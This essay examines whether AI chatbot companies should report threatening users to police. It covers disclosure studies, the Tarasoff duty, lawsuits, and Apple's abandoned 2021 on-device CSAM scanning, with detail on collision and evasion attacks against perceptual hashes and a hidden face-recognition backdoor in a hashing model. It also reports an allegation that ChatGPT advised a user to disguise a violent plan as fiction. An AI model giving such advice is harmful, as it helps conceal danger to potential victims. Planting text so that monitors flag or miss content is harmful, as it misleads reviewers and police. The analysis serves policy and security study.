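In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues checked how much of this the largest US chatbot companies disclose. They collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, including privacy policies, safety notices and reports on government requests. Three of the researchers then independently assessed each company on eight points. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, and they settled the rest by majority.

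No company stated that a target must be identifiable or specified which facts lead to a report. None promised to tell users that it had reported them, although five have a principle of notifying users about government requests for their data. No company explained which of its documents takes precedence when one is narrow and another broad.

That omission matters most for OpenAI, whose safety notice was the most specific. The notice limits police referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, and OpenAI had earlier said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. But OpenAI's privacy policy, updated in September 2026, still allows it to share data with governments to protect rights and property, among other purposes. A user who reads only the notice will think OpenAI may report much less than the policy allows.

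The other companies' published limits are looser. Anthropic's policy depends on a "good-faith belief", and its consumer terms leave reporting to its sole discretion. Google and xAI don't specify that reports would go to the police. Brinsa, writing about Anthropic's referrals in San Francisco and Florida, complains that he can't find a description of who decides, how fast, or against what threshold.

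The study's results warrant caution. The evaluators read only public documents, so they could not test whether companies follow their published rules or have stricter internal ones. All three worked from the same guidelines, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They first treated the broad policies as governing, and on that reading no company had limited its referrals to threats to life or physical safety. OpenAI's result improved when they gave precedence to documents specifically about referrals. The finding that no company publishes the decisive facts is more reliable because it holds under either reading.

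A statutory threshold could improve on this even for people who distrust mandates, because users could read it, courts could interpret it, and a company could not quietly change it after bad press. But Bill C-34 shows that criteria can be published without making reporting compulsory.

### The therapist's duty

Supporters of a duty to report often start from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

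Lior's essay *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, published by Lawfare in April 2026, proposes that AI companies could owe a similar duty to protect or warn. In Cheon and colleagues' summary, the duty would be narrow and courts would apply it case by case. The analogy has some force because people confide in chatbots, including about violence, and a company whose reviewer has read a threat knows something that the potential victim does not.

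A therapist's duty to warn is hard to apply to AI companies. A therapist has training, can ask her patient another question, and may have known him for months, while a reviewer at an AI company usually has a transcript from a stranger. The duty to warn is also an exception to a general duty of confidentiality, which AI companies don't owe their users. If lawmakers copied only the exception, companies would report users as therapists do but have no obligation to keep everything else secret.

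Scale is another difficulty. A therapist listens to each patient herself, but roughly a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and software scans their conversations before any employee reads them. As with reporting duties, a court would have to decide whether an automated flag counts as knowledge. Lior's proposal is much more plausible if the duty starts only when a person has judged the threat serious, but that narrower duty might not have covered Tumbler Ridge.

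*Tarasoff* is also a strange precedent for a law about calling the police, because the psychologist did call them but failed to protect the victim. A California lawsuit against OpenAI makes a complaint closer to the one in *Tarasoff*. A woman suing as Jane Doe says that the company knew her stalker was dangerous but warned none of the people named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She alleges that OpenAI had flagged his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and that its safety staff then reviewed chats naming his targets.

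A company that has only a potential victim's first name and no address would struggle to warn them directly, and a mistaken warning could frighten someone needlessly. The police can find people and check whether the user owns a gun. But a bill that ends the company's responsibility once it calls the police would leave out the potential victim, whom the *Tarasoff* rule was designed to protect.

### Accountability and surveillance

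One family among the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs alleges that OpenAI banned the account for violent activity but did not report it, according to *MobileSyrup*. The plaintiffs' case is that the ban protected OpenAI's service from the user but did not warn anyone in the town. Only the company could have made that phone call, and it would have taken very little effort.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants changes to Canada's Criminal Code that would create "a clear line to accountability" for AI companies, a request that goes beyond police reporting. The federal justice minister's office answered that criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also thinks existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

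The plaintiffs still have to connect OpenAI's silence with the deaths. If police had visited Van Rootselaar in June 2025, they might have found grounds to act, or they might have found a teenager who said she had been writing fiction. Either way, the effect of the visit could have faded over the eight months before the deaths. This uncertainty weakens the claim that a report would have saved lives, but there is still a case for a duty to report, because the police can investigate only what they hear about.

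In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist argues against pressing companies to report more. He sees little difference between a chatbot prompt and a search query, an email or a text message, and thinks all of them deserve the same protection from proactive monitoring. He recalls that in 2021 the Canadian government suggested requiring online platforms to monitor their services and report quickly to the police. Critics warned that this would lead companies to over-report and to watch lawful speech, and the government later added privacy safeguards to its bill.

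Geist mainly objects to making companies monitor their users, whereas the families complain about a company that had already done so. A duty to report only threats that employees have read and judged serious would meet much of his objection, but it would not settle his concern about over-reporting. A company that is penalized for failing to report a killer, but not for reporting a harmless user, will send the police its doubtful cases.

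Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues in an Epoch Times opinion piece that Bill C-34's penalties will have that effect even though the bill doesn't require police reports. A mandate could lessen the pressure by punishing only companies that knowingly fail to report, and by protecting those that review a conversation in good faith and decide not to call the police. Some supporters of chatbot regulation share the worry. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* favours risk assessments and independent enforcement, and cautions against a "reporting-first approach" on privacy and constitutional grounds.

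### Whether users would stop confiding

Opponents of mandates predict that people who fear being reported will stop telling chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts, including people who might have accepted help. The best-known evidence followed Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about the extent of US government surveillance. Marthews and Tucker found in 2014 that people searched less for terms they thought might attract the government's attention after the revelations, and Penney found in 2016 that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles also fell. In a survey Penney published in 2017, most respondents said they would be more careful about what they searched for if they knew the government monitored online activity.

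All three studies concern government surveillance, and Cheon and colleagues, who cite them, say the evidence is by analogy. A company that reports a few users after human review might frighten people less than a secret state programme did, or it might frighten them more, because people tell a chatbot things they would never type into an encyclopedia's search box.

Research on chatbot users is closer to the subject, but it doesn't directly measure how police referral affects what they disclose. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that users weigh privacy risks against benefits when deciding what to disclose. Tran and colleagues reported in 2025 that users' acceptance of disclosure to third parties depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A police referral usually satisfies neither condition. These findings make a chilling effect plausible, but they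 don't show how large it would be or whether it would fall mainly on people seeking help. Cheon and colleagues leave to future research whether knowing about referral policies makes people less likely to seek help.

The fear probably depends on both how often companies report users and what happens after a report. In Florida, the words typed to Claude became the basis of a felony charge. Some threat laws presuppose that a threat reached another person, or at least that another person could see it, and the courts will have to decide whether text written only to an AI qualifies. Cheon and colleagues propose requiring a judge's approval before a referred conversation can be used to punish the user for the conversation itself. They model this on a US rule that restricts the use of addiction-treatment records against patients. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes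 under ordinary procedures.

Under such a rule, the police could still go to the woman's home and find out whether she had a gun. An innocent user who was reported by mistake would face a frightening visit, but would be less likely to end up with a criminal record.

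## Where would the detection run? Apple's 2021 proposal

If a company can't read its users' chats, as with a model that runs entirely on a laptop, any search for dangerous messages has to run on the user's device. In 2021 Apple designed an elaborate system of this kind for photos but never launched it. It would have checked pictures on iPhones for known CSAM and reported people who had a collection of it.

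Apple announced the plan that August, together with warnings for children about sexual pictures in its Messages app and advice from Siri on reporting abuse. The scanning would have started in the United States and covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. Those photos were not end-to-end encrypted, so Apple could have scanned them on its servers, as other companies did. In Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla called the choice to scan on the device "a little puzzling". He guessed that Apple meant to encrypt the photos end to end later and wanted to have an answer ready when asked about abuse images.

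Apple said it chose on-device matching to protect privacy. A company that scans on its servers has to process every customer's photos in readable form. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) says that with on-device matching, the company would learn about users' photos only if they had a collection of known abuse images, and then only about those images.

### From a photo to a report

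Under Apple's proposal, the phone would compute a perceptual hash of a picture before uploading it, using a program called NeuralHash. A neural network turns the picture into a set of numbers, which are then reduced to a short string of ones and zeros. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains that engineers train the network on pairs of images until it recognizes altered copies of a picture without confusing them with other pictures. Like other hash matching, NeuralHash finds only pictures that somebody has already catalogued.

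The phone would also hold a list of hashes of known abuse images. Apple had no legal right to possess the images, so it could not compute the hashes itself and relied on NCMEC and similar organisations abroad. It planned to keep only hashes that at least two organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently. Apple would then "blind" the list, scrambling every hash with a secret number and filling empty table entries with random values, so that the phone's owner could not read it. Anyone who could read the list might alter abuse images until they no longer matched, or send other people harmless pictures that matched.

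To compare the beach photo with this unreadable list, Apple used private set intersection, a technique for finding out which items two parties have in common without revealing the rest. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, set out the mathematics. They convert each hash into a point on an elliptic curve. Such points can be added together or multiplied by a whole number, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the product to the number. Let *a* be Apple's secret number, *G* a fixed public point, and *H(x)* the point for an image *x* on the list. The table on the phone then contains *P = a·H(x)*, and Apple also publishes *L = a·G*. For a photo *y*, the phone generates two random numbers, *b* and *c*, and computes:

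*Q = b·H(y) + c·G*

*S = b·P + c·L*

The phone derives an encryption key from *S*, uses it to encrypt a small packet of data called a safety voucher, and uploads the voucher with the photo and *Q*. If the photo matches the list entry, *H(x)* and *H(y)* are the same point, so *S* equals *a·Q*. Apple can then multiply *Q* by its secret number *a* to get *S*, derive the key and decrypt the voucher. If the photo doesn't match, this gives the wrong key and Apple can't decrypt the voucher. The phone does the same calculations in both cases, so neither it nor its owner can tell whether there was a match.

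Opening a voucher reveals only a second encrypted layer, which contains the photo's hash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. The same key decrypts this layer in every voucher from one phone, and each genuine match supplies one share of that key.

This is threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that nobody can reconstruct it without a minimum number of them. If the minimum is two, the secret can be the number where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share can be another point on that line. One share isn't enough to find the secret because infinitely many lines pass through a single point, but two shares determine the line and therefore where it crosses the axis. Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30 matching photos, which requires a more complicated curve that takes 30 points to determine.

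The server could still count the outer layers it had opened, and a user with a count of three could become a suspect. To obscure the count, phones would occasionally replace a real voucher with a synthetic one, which opens like a match but contains no valid share. Apple could not tell synthetic vouchers from real matches until an account had passed the threshold.

Sarah Jamie Lewis, a privacy researcher, objected in Open Privacy's *Obfuscated Apples* that synthetic vouchers add noise but do not hide the signal. If phones sent a synthetic voucher for 1 per cent of photos, a user with 1,000 photos would be expected to produce about ten openable vouchers, so one with 25 would stand out. Rescorla made a similar point but added that Apple could blur these estimates by varying the rate from phone to phone. The synthetic vouchers would have reduced, but not eliminated, what Apple could infer about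 an account below the threshold.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's server would run a second, different perceptual hash on the low-resolution copies to reject pictures that someone had doctored to fool NeuralHash. Employees would then look at the copies. If they saw abuse, they would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC. The user could appeal to get the account back.

### Why thirty matches

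Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) reports that NeuralHash produced three false matches when the company compared 100 million innocent photographs with NCMEC's list. A separate test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults produced none. To be safe, Apple assumed a rate of one false match per million photos. It called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, though the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

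At one false match per million photos, an innocent user with 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average. The chance of having none is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 90.5 per cent. If a single match were enough for a flag, the system would therefore flag about 9.5 per cent of innocent accounts of this size. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and for a threshold of 30 matches, assuming that each photo's error is independent of the others.

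| False matches per photo | Expected in 100,000 photos | Chance of a flag at 1 match | Chance of a flag at 30 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 million (measured) | 0.003 | 0.3% | Effectively zero |
| 1 in a million (assumed) | 0.1 | 9.5% | About 3 in 10^63 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% | About 1 in 4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Practically certain | Practically certain |

Apple aimed to wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion. For this user, a threshold of eight matches would have met that target. Apple chose 30 because it assumed that every library was larger than the largest one it stored. By the same calculation, 30 meets the target even for someone with five million photos.

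As the last two rows show, this threshold still works well with a detector that is wrong once in 10,000 photos, but a detector that is wrong once in 1,000 would flag almost every innocent account of this size.

False matches may not be independent, because people take bursts of nearly identical pictures and NeuralHash is designed to give such pictures the same hash. The protocol gives each photo its own identifier, so thirty shots of one sandcastle could count as thirty matches. In the extreme case where all 100,000 of a user's photos came in bursts of 30, there would be about 3,300 independent chances of a false match, and the risk of a flag would be roughly 1 in 300. Apple's second hash and its reviewers would probably catch such an error, but the one-in-a-trillion figure would no longer be accurate for the automatic part of the system.

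The calculation also covers only accidental matches. Researchers soon learned to make harmless-looking pictures that match the list, and an attacker could send these to someone. The second hash and the reviewers offer some protection here too, but not against someone who puts real abuse images in another person's library, because every check would correctly confirm that the images are abuse.

### Objections and Apple's replies

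Security researchers, civil-liberties groups, politicians and some of Apple's own employees criticised the plan within days, but few disputed the cryptography. In *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage* (Schneier on Security, 2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier warned that governments could use the system for other kinds of surveillance once it existed.

The mathematics works for any image. Rescorla gave the example of a famous digital artwork. If Apple added its hash to the list, the same system would find everyone who had kept enough copies of listed pictures. A government might have wanted the same for a banned cartoon or a photograph of a protest. Apple answered in a Q&A document, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM FAQ* (2021), that "we will not accede to any government's request to expand it". 9to5Mac pointed out that this promise assumed Apple would be legally free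 to refuse. Chinese law had already required Apple to remove news and VPN apps and to keep Chinese customers' iCloud data on servers owned by a government-controlled company.

Users also could not check what was on the list. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) acknowledges that existing server scanning had the same defect. But Apple, unlike those services, claimed to protect privacy, and the paper argues that the lack of accountability made its claims "ring hollow". It proposes cryptographic ways to give the public more confidence in the system, but accepts that these could not solve every problem.

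Apple's review, published a few days later, contains a serious answer. The list would ship inside the operating system and be identical for every user in the world, so Apple could not secretly send a different version to a dissident. Apple would publish a "root hash", a single fingerprint of the whole encrypted list, which users could compare with the one on their own phones. Outside auditors could confirm that every entry came from at least two organisations under separate governments. If those organisations submitted a political image, Apple's reviewers would see that it was not abuse and would not file a report.

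These measures would have made secret tampering much harder. But auditors could not have seen the original images, so they could have confirmed only that Apple had combined the lists correctly. Two cooperating governments could have put the same picture on both lists. Apple's employees would then have been the last safeguard, and the company could only promise to refuse any order to change their instructions. Apple's claim that users would not have to trust it or any other single body was therefore too strong.

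In Apple's favour, a government that could force it to alter this system could also have forced it to scan photos on its servers, where they were not end-to-end encrypted. The 2021 design was harder to abuse secretly than server scanning. It compares less well with end-to-end encrypted storage without any scanning, because Apple would then have no photos it could search.

Many people objected simply because the phone belonged to them. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the idea that personal devices should be designed to spy on their owners and report what they find. Another critic wrote on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, that Apple had "made a gamble that normalizes surveillance". Apple replied that the software would process only photos the user chose to store on Apple's servers, and that anyone could stop it by turning off iCloud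 Photos.

That reply describes a setting in the software. Rescorla noted that nothing technical prevented Apple from scanning photos that never left the phone. A later update could have changed the setting, although outside researchers might have noticed, since the code would have been on their phones too.

### The researchers who had built one already

Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, two computer scientists at Princeton University, had worked on the same problem for two years before Apple's announcement. They valued encryption, but the spread of abuse images on encrypted services horrified them. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) presents several ways to match images in encrypted messages without giving the service access to everything else. Like Apple's design, some versions also keep the list of target images secret and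 hide matches from users. Kulshrestha and Mayer judged the designs practical for phones.

On 19 August 2021 they published an article in the *Washington Post* under a headline saying that they had built a system like Apple's and "concluded the tech was dangerous". They had found no way to restrict it to abuse images. Whoever ran the service could substitute a different list, such as one of political material, without users knowing, so they had warned against their own design in the paper.

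Their warning matters because they had shown that such a system could work and had professional reasons to promote it. But it is a judgement about how institutions would behave, and building the software gave them no special knowledge of that. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule and published root hash also partly address the danger of a substituted list. The *Post*'s own editorial board disagreed with them, holding that Apple's tool involved privacy trade-offs, as all the others did (Mind Matters, 2021).

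### The case for scanning

Child-protection advocates begin their case with the victims. Each image on NCMEC's list records a crime against a real child, who may know for decades that strangers are still storing and exchanging it. Analysts have already confirmed what the image shows, so a computer can find copies without guessing what anyone intends.

Apple's system would have ignored family pictures of children in the bath, which a nudity classifier might flag, because no organisation had catalogued them. It also would not have flagged somebody who had received one illegal image by accident. Supporters could reasonably argue that critics who rejected a design with a threshold of 30 matches, two hashes and human review would reject any scanning of private storage. Many critics would have agreed that this was their position.

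The weakness in the supporters' case was that an informed offender could easily escape detection by turning off iCloud Photos. The system would still have caught careless offenders, and server scanning elsewhere shows that there are many of them. But catching careful ones would have required scanning photos that stayed on the phone, which was the expansion critics expected.

### Delay, withdrawal and a change of argument

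Apple had planned to introduce the scanning by the end of 2021. On 3 September it postponed the launch to gather more opinions and make improvements, citing feedback from customers, researchers and advocacy groups. In December 2022 it told *Wired* that it had dropped the plan. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," it said in a statement reproduced in Gizmodo's *Apple Officially Cancels Its Plans to Scan iCloud*. At about the same time, Apple introduced optional end-to-end encryption for more iCloud data, including photos. Rescorla had guessed correctly about the encryption, but Apple introduced it without the scanning.

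Apple abandoned the reporting but kept using on-device detection for purposes that don't require it, including the feature that warns children. According to the current version of Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children*, software on a child's device detects nudity in pictures and videos, blurs them and offers help. In the 2021 version, parents of children under 13 could choose to receive an alert if the child viewed or sent the picture anyway, but the device no longer alerts anyone.

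In August 2023 the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, demanded that Apple "detect, report, and remove" abuse material from iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, refused. In his letter (Apple, 2023), he argued that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves. He also warned that looking for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could create a desire to search encrypted messages. According to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Further Clarity on Why It Abandoned Plan to Detect CSAM* (2023), Apple had concluded after consulting researchers and advocates that it could not go ahead, even with a mechanism built to preserve privacy.

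Two years earlier Apple had dismissed the same warning by promising to refuse any demand to expand the system. Apple had since lost confidence that it, or anyone, could keep such a system to one purpose, though the letter identifies no flaw in the cryptography or error in the calculation. This change of mind carries some weight because Apple understood the design better than anybody else. A sceptic might object that by 2023 Apple was selling encrypted storage and had a commercial interest in this argument.

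The Heat Initiative has not accepted the answer. Sarah Gardner, the group's chief executive, joined what she called the fifth protest at Apple since 2023, held at the company's 2026 developer conference. In a statement published in UltraViolet's *At WWDC, Advocates Demand New CEO John Ternus Stop Enabling the Spread*, she accused Apple of making money from storing and sharing illegal pictures.

### The lawsuits

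Two abuse survivors, using the names Amy and Jessica, sued Apple in 2024. They alleged that images of their abuse had circulated on iCloud for years and that Apple had chosen not to use available technology to find them. Their evidence included Apple's abandoned 2021 plan. According to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, they sought to represent about 2,680 victims and claimed $32.8 billion. Apple answered that it had dropped NeuralHash to avoid risks to users' security and privacy.

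Judge Noël Wise of the federal court in San Jose dismissed a first version of the complaint but let the plaintiffs amend it. On 13 July 2026 she dismissed the case again, this time without permission to refile. She relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that largely protects online services from liability for what their users post or store. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026), she also wrote that no existing law requires companies to search for and report CSAM on their own initiative, and that lawmakers, not her court, would have to fix the problem. Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* quotes her remark that victims "deserve better". The plaintiffs' lawyers said in July that they were considering an appeal.

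West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, brought a separate case in February 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law. He claims Apple's business practices and design decisions protect abuse material from detection. The case moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in July (Dickerson 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*), where it was still pending that month. The state may hope to avoid Section 230 by challenging the product's design instead of the users' files, although the survivors also complained about Apple's choices and lost.

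If the plaintiffs win either case, companies could have a duty to search that no legislature voted for. A company facing claims of $32.8 billion for not scanning would have a strong reason to scan even if no statute required it. This pressure may be stronger on chatbot companies, because Section 230 protects a service from liability for other people's content, and a chatbot's answers are the company's own product. AI companies therefore cannot count on the defence that has protected Apple so far.

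### What carries over to AI

The matching technique can be applied to chatbots only for files, such as pictures that users upload. To judge whether a message is a threat, a monitoring system has to process the whole sentence and usually the conversation around it. Private set intersection was meant to avoid that access.

A law could apply the threshold to AI chats by forbidding employees to open a user's chats until software had flagged several of them, and encryption could enforce that rule. But a threshold suits threats less well than abuse images, which tend to come in collections, because one message may be the only warning of a shooting. A threshold of 30 would have kept Anthropic's reviewers from seeing either of the Florida woman's alleged threats.

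A threshold would also protect fewer innocent people if the system scanned text, because errors about text are not independent. False photo matches are coincidences, so a user with one is unlikely to have 29 more, except in a burst of near-identical photos. But a crime novelist may write 30 alarming messages in an afternoon, and a classifier that wrongly flags the first will probably flag the rest, so the one-in-a-trillion calculation would not apply to her.

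Apple's plans for public checking would be useful for an AI model that runs on the user's own device. A law could require the monitoring software to be identical for all users, with a published fingerprint and independent audits. Researchers could then check whether anyone had changed it. These safeguards don't come automatically when the model runs on a company's servers. There, the equivalent of Apple's list is a trained classifier or written instructions to a reasoning model about what to flag.

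Cryptography can limit what a provider learns about people whose content doesn't match, but it can't determine what should count as a match. In 2021, the limit on what counted was Apple's promise to refuse governments that asked it to expand the list. A reporting mandate would remove that protection, because a government would have written the first list and could amend it.

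## Can the detector be fooled, repurposed or avoided?

Apple estimated that its system would wrongly flag one account in a trillion, but the estimate did not account for people causing errors on purpose. An early version of NeuralHash was already present in iOS 14, and outsiders took about two weeks to reverse-engineer it. Abelson and colleagues report that within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made innocent pictures that matched unrelated ones and had released a toolkit for making more.

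### Innocent pictures that match

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) tested NeuralHash on 10,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard research collection, using 20,580 photos of dogs in place of the secret list of abuse images. The researchers altered the ImageNet photos and gave 90.81 per cent of them the same hash as one of the dog photos. The changes sometimes left conspicuous patches of colour but were often hard to notice. Accidental matches are far rarer. ImageNet's 14 million images form about 98 trillion pairs, and Abelson and colleagues show two that match by chance.

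Apple's threshold of 30 matches, its second hash and its reviewers would have made it hard to frame someone with such pictures. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* argues more generally that every image detector produces false matches, so companies and child-protection organisations already check matches before the police get involved.

That addresses the worry about framing fairly well, but not the worry about flooding. Reviewers have to open false matches to dismiss them, and Abelson and colleagues point out that protesters, or people who trade abuse images, could use the toolkit to overwhelm the reviewers.

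Struppek and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a government controls the scanning. The government could alter pictures that supporters of a banned movement often share so that they match the list, post them on social media, and see whose phones flag them. Human review would not protect anyone if the reviewers worked for that government.

### Abuse images that escape

Hiding an image from NeuralHash was even easier. Struppek and colleagues altered the hash of every one of their 10,000 test photos with changes that people could hardly see. When they changed only a few pixels per photo, 21.5 on average, they still succeeded with 98.21 per cent. They counted a change to even one of the hash's 96 bits as a success. One bit is enough to hide a photo because NeuralHash treats two pictures as a match only if their hashes are identical.

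An offender without any of this skill could have evaded the detector by mirroring a picture in an ordinary image editor, which changed 29 per cent of the bits on average. The recipient could then mirror it back. Moderate compression, which many messaging apps apply automatically, changed about 2 per cent, or roughly two bits, so some copies would have escaped detection even if nobody had tried to evade it.

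A detection system can count near matches as well as exact ones. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested five hashing methods that work this way, including Facebook's PDQ but not NeuralHash. They tried to hide 10,000 ImageNet images and succeeded with all of them on four methods and all but one on the fifth. Their attack required only the ability to compute hashes, which anyone has if the scanner runs on their phone.

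Accepting looser matches would make evasion harder, but Jain and colleagues estimated that it would probably mean flagging and decrypting more than a billion images a day. Adding the altered images to the detector's list wouldn't help much, because the attack could produce many different alterations of the same image.

These results describe the hashing methods of 2021 and 2022, so anyone choosing a method now should run new tests. They also measure what a person could do if he tried, but they are a poor guide to how many offenders would try. The finding that matters for legislators is that a scanner on the user's device lets an attacker practise fooling it in private, without limit. A scanner on a company's server doesn't, although Abelson and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can fool server systems too, with a limited number of attempts.

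### Threats, stories and quotations

A user can hide a violent plan from a chatbot's monitoring system by leaving most of it out, whereas an abuse image has to stay recognisable to be of any use to its recipient. The user can ask about a building's opening hours on Monday and about rifles on Thursday without saying why. They can also say the plan is for a novel, as ChatGPT allegedly advised Jesse Van Rootselaar to do before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

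Monitoring on a chatbot company's servers should in some ways be harder to fool than Apple's phone scanner would have been. The user cannot run the detector at home or see whether a message has triggered it. The company can compare a user's conversations over several weeks, and it can ban an account that seems to be testing its monitoring. A user who hides what they want from the chatbot will also get less useful help.

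But a company that treats fiction as a likely disguise will flag novelists. In 2021 Abelson and colleagues thought it was hard for software to work out the topic and intent of large amounts of text. They also expected the errors to affect some groups more than others. For example, a system trained on Albanian slang for drugs and guns, but on little innocent Albanian, might wrongly flag ordinary Albanian speakers.

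Language models have since become much better at reading context, and companies now use them for monitoring. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these models distinguish a threat from a joke, a short story or a quotation in real conversations, because the error rates of police referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public, as Christakis found.

Even the companies may not know their detectors' error rates, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer for each conversation, and often nobody can establish it. The man who named Anthropic's chief executive as his target told a newspaper that he had been joking. Until someone finds out whether that is true, nobody can score the report as a false alarm or as a correct warning that may have prevented a murder.

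Other cases do have right answers. A passage from a published thriller or a song lyric isn't a threat, and a court transcript quotes somebody else's threat. Before a reporting duty takes effect, legislators could require a company to publish its system's results on a large collection of such texts in every language it offers. The results would give the public some idea of how often the system mistakes writers, journalists and lawyers for future killers, though they wouldn't show how well it identifies actual ones.

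Deliberate false alarms are a neglected problem, and they are easier to produce with text than with images. Making a harmless photo match a flagged one in NeuralHash, Apple's image-matching system, required special software. A man who wants to make it look as if his ex-wife is planning a shooting only has to type a message on her unlocked phone. A reviewer who opens the chat will see what looks like a real threat from her account. Abelson and colleagues warn that scanning systems rarely take account of attackers who live with the victim or know her passwords.

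AI assistants also read emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote. If a monitoring system doesn't separate this text from what the user typed, a stranger could get someone flagged by sending them an email. Reviewers could usually recognize these cases if they could see where each passage came from. A law could require any report to the police to include that information, along with a warning that the account holder may not have written the flagged text.

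### A face hidden in the hash

The attackers discussed so far are outsiders. The people who build or supply the detector have more power over it because they can change what it looks for.

*Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an image-matching program can also be trained to secretly recognise one chosen person. The researchers trained such programs for ten people from a research collection of faces. The typical program flagged 67.2 per cent of new photos of its target, while an ordinary image-matching program flagged 1.2 per cent. It found copies of listed images as well as the ordinary program did, and it didn't recognise other people. A single program trained to find all ten targets flagged 51.3 per cent of their photos.

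The face recognition was crude. Only about half the photos that the typical program flagged as its target showed that person, and results varied a lot between targets. It also needed many photos of the target to train on, reaching the 67.2 per cent with 100 but only 34.7 per cent with 25. A government could easily find 100 photos of a well-known opposition politician.

An auditor would have had difficulty noticing the hidden feature. The system produced about 2,800 false matches per million images with or without it, because ordinary errors far outnumbered the extra ones. The list of targets needed only one additional entry, which could look like genuine illegal material. Dog photos again stood in for that material in the experiment. An auditor could expose the program by testing it on photos of the target, but would have to guess who the target was.

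The attacker would have to supply the matching program, get the altered picture onto the list and see the flagged photos. Apple's plan would have made this difficult, because Apple wrote NeuralHash and its own employees would have reviewed the matches and rejected a stranger's holiday pictures. A government agency that provided the program, ran the list and received the matches directly would meet all three conditions.

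Whether any democratic government would take on all these roles is disputed. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* calls it facile to claim that companies would have to embed government-written code, and argues that no competent, responsible government would ask for this. Jain and colleagues reply, in effect, that proposed laws would give official bodies the power to provide detection tools. Legislators can settle the matter by stating in a bill that the agency that receives reports may not write the detector or choose its targets.

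Chatbot monitoring on a company's own servers is vulnerable to a much simpler version of this attack. An employee who wants to find everyone who mentions a particular dissident can search the stored conversations for her name. Nobody has to hide a second purpose in the monitoring software, because outsiders can't examine it.

### What the public can check

Kulshrestha and Mayer, the Princeton researchers who had warned against their own scanning system in 2021, later worked with Sarah Scheffler on ways to make such systems more accountable. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes cryptographic methods for doing this without revealing the list of targets. Outside groups could certify that they had approved the list, the operator could prove that a particular lawful picture was not on it, and users whose pictures matched by mistake would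 eventually find out.

If people suspected a government of searching for a famous photograph of a protest, the operator could use the proof about lawful pictures to show that the photograph was not on the list. Nobody would have to look at an abuse image to check. Apple's published root hash could only have shown that everyone had the same list.

But the proof covers only the pictures that somebody thought to ask about. Certification depends on the honesty and independence of the groups that provide it. It might not stop the hidden face recognition, because the extra entry looks like an abuse image and the code that recognises faces is in the matching program. By the time users are notified of a mistake, a stranger may already have seen their photos. Scheffler and colleagues themselves write that doubts about the list and the software "cannot be fully resolved by technology alone". A proof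 also cannot prevent a parliament from openly voting to add new material.

### Why words are easier to widen than fingerprints

Green Dam, a program that China required on all new personal computers from 2009, is an early example of a scanner with a second purpose. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. According to Abelson and colleagues, the program was so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the computer.

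Keyword scanning is still in use. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) describes the chat function of YY, a Chinese video platform. The app checks messages against three blacklists that the company regularly updates. When it finds a listed word, it sends the message to a server with the identities of the sender and recipient. The company can start monitoring a new subject by adding a word to a blacklist.

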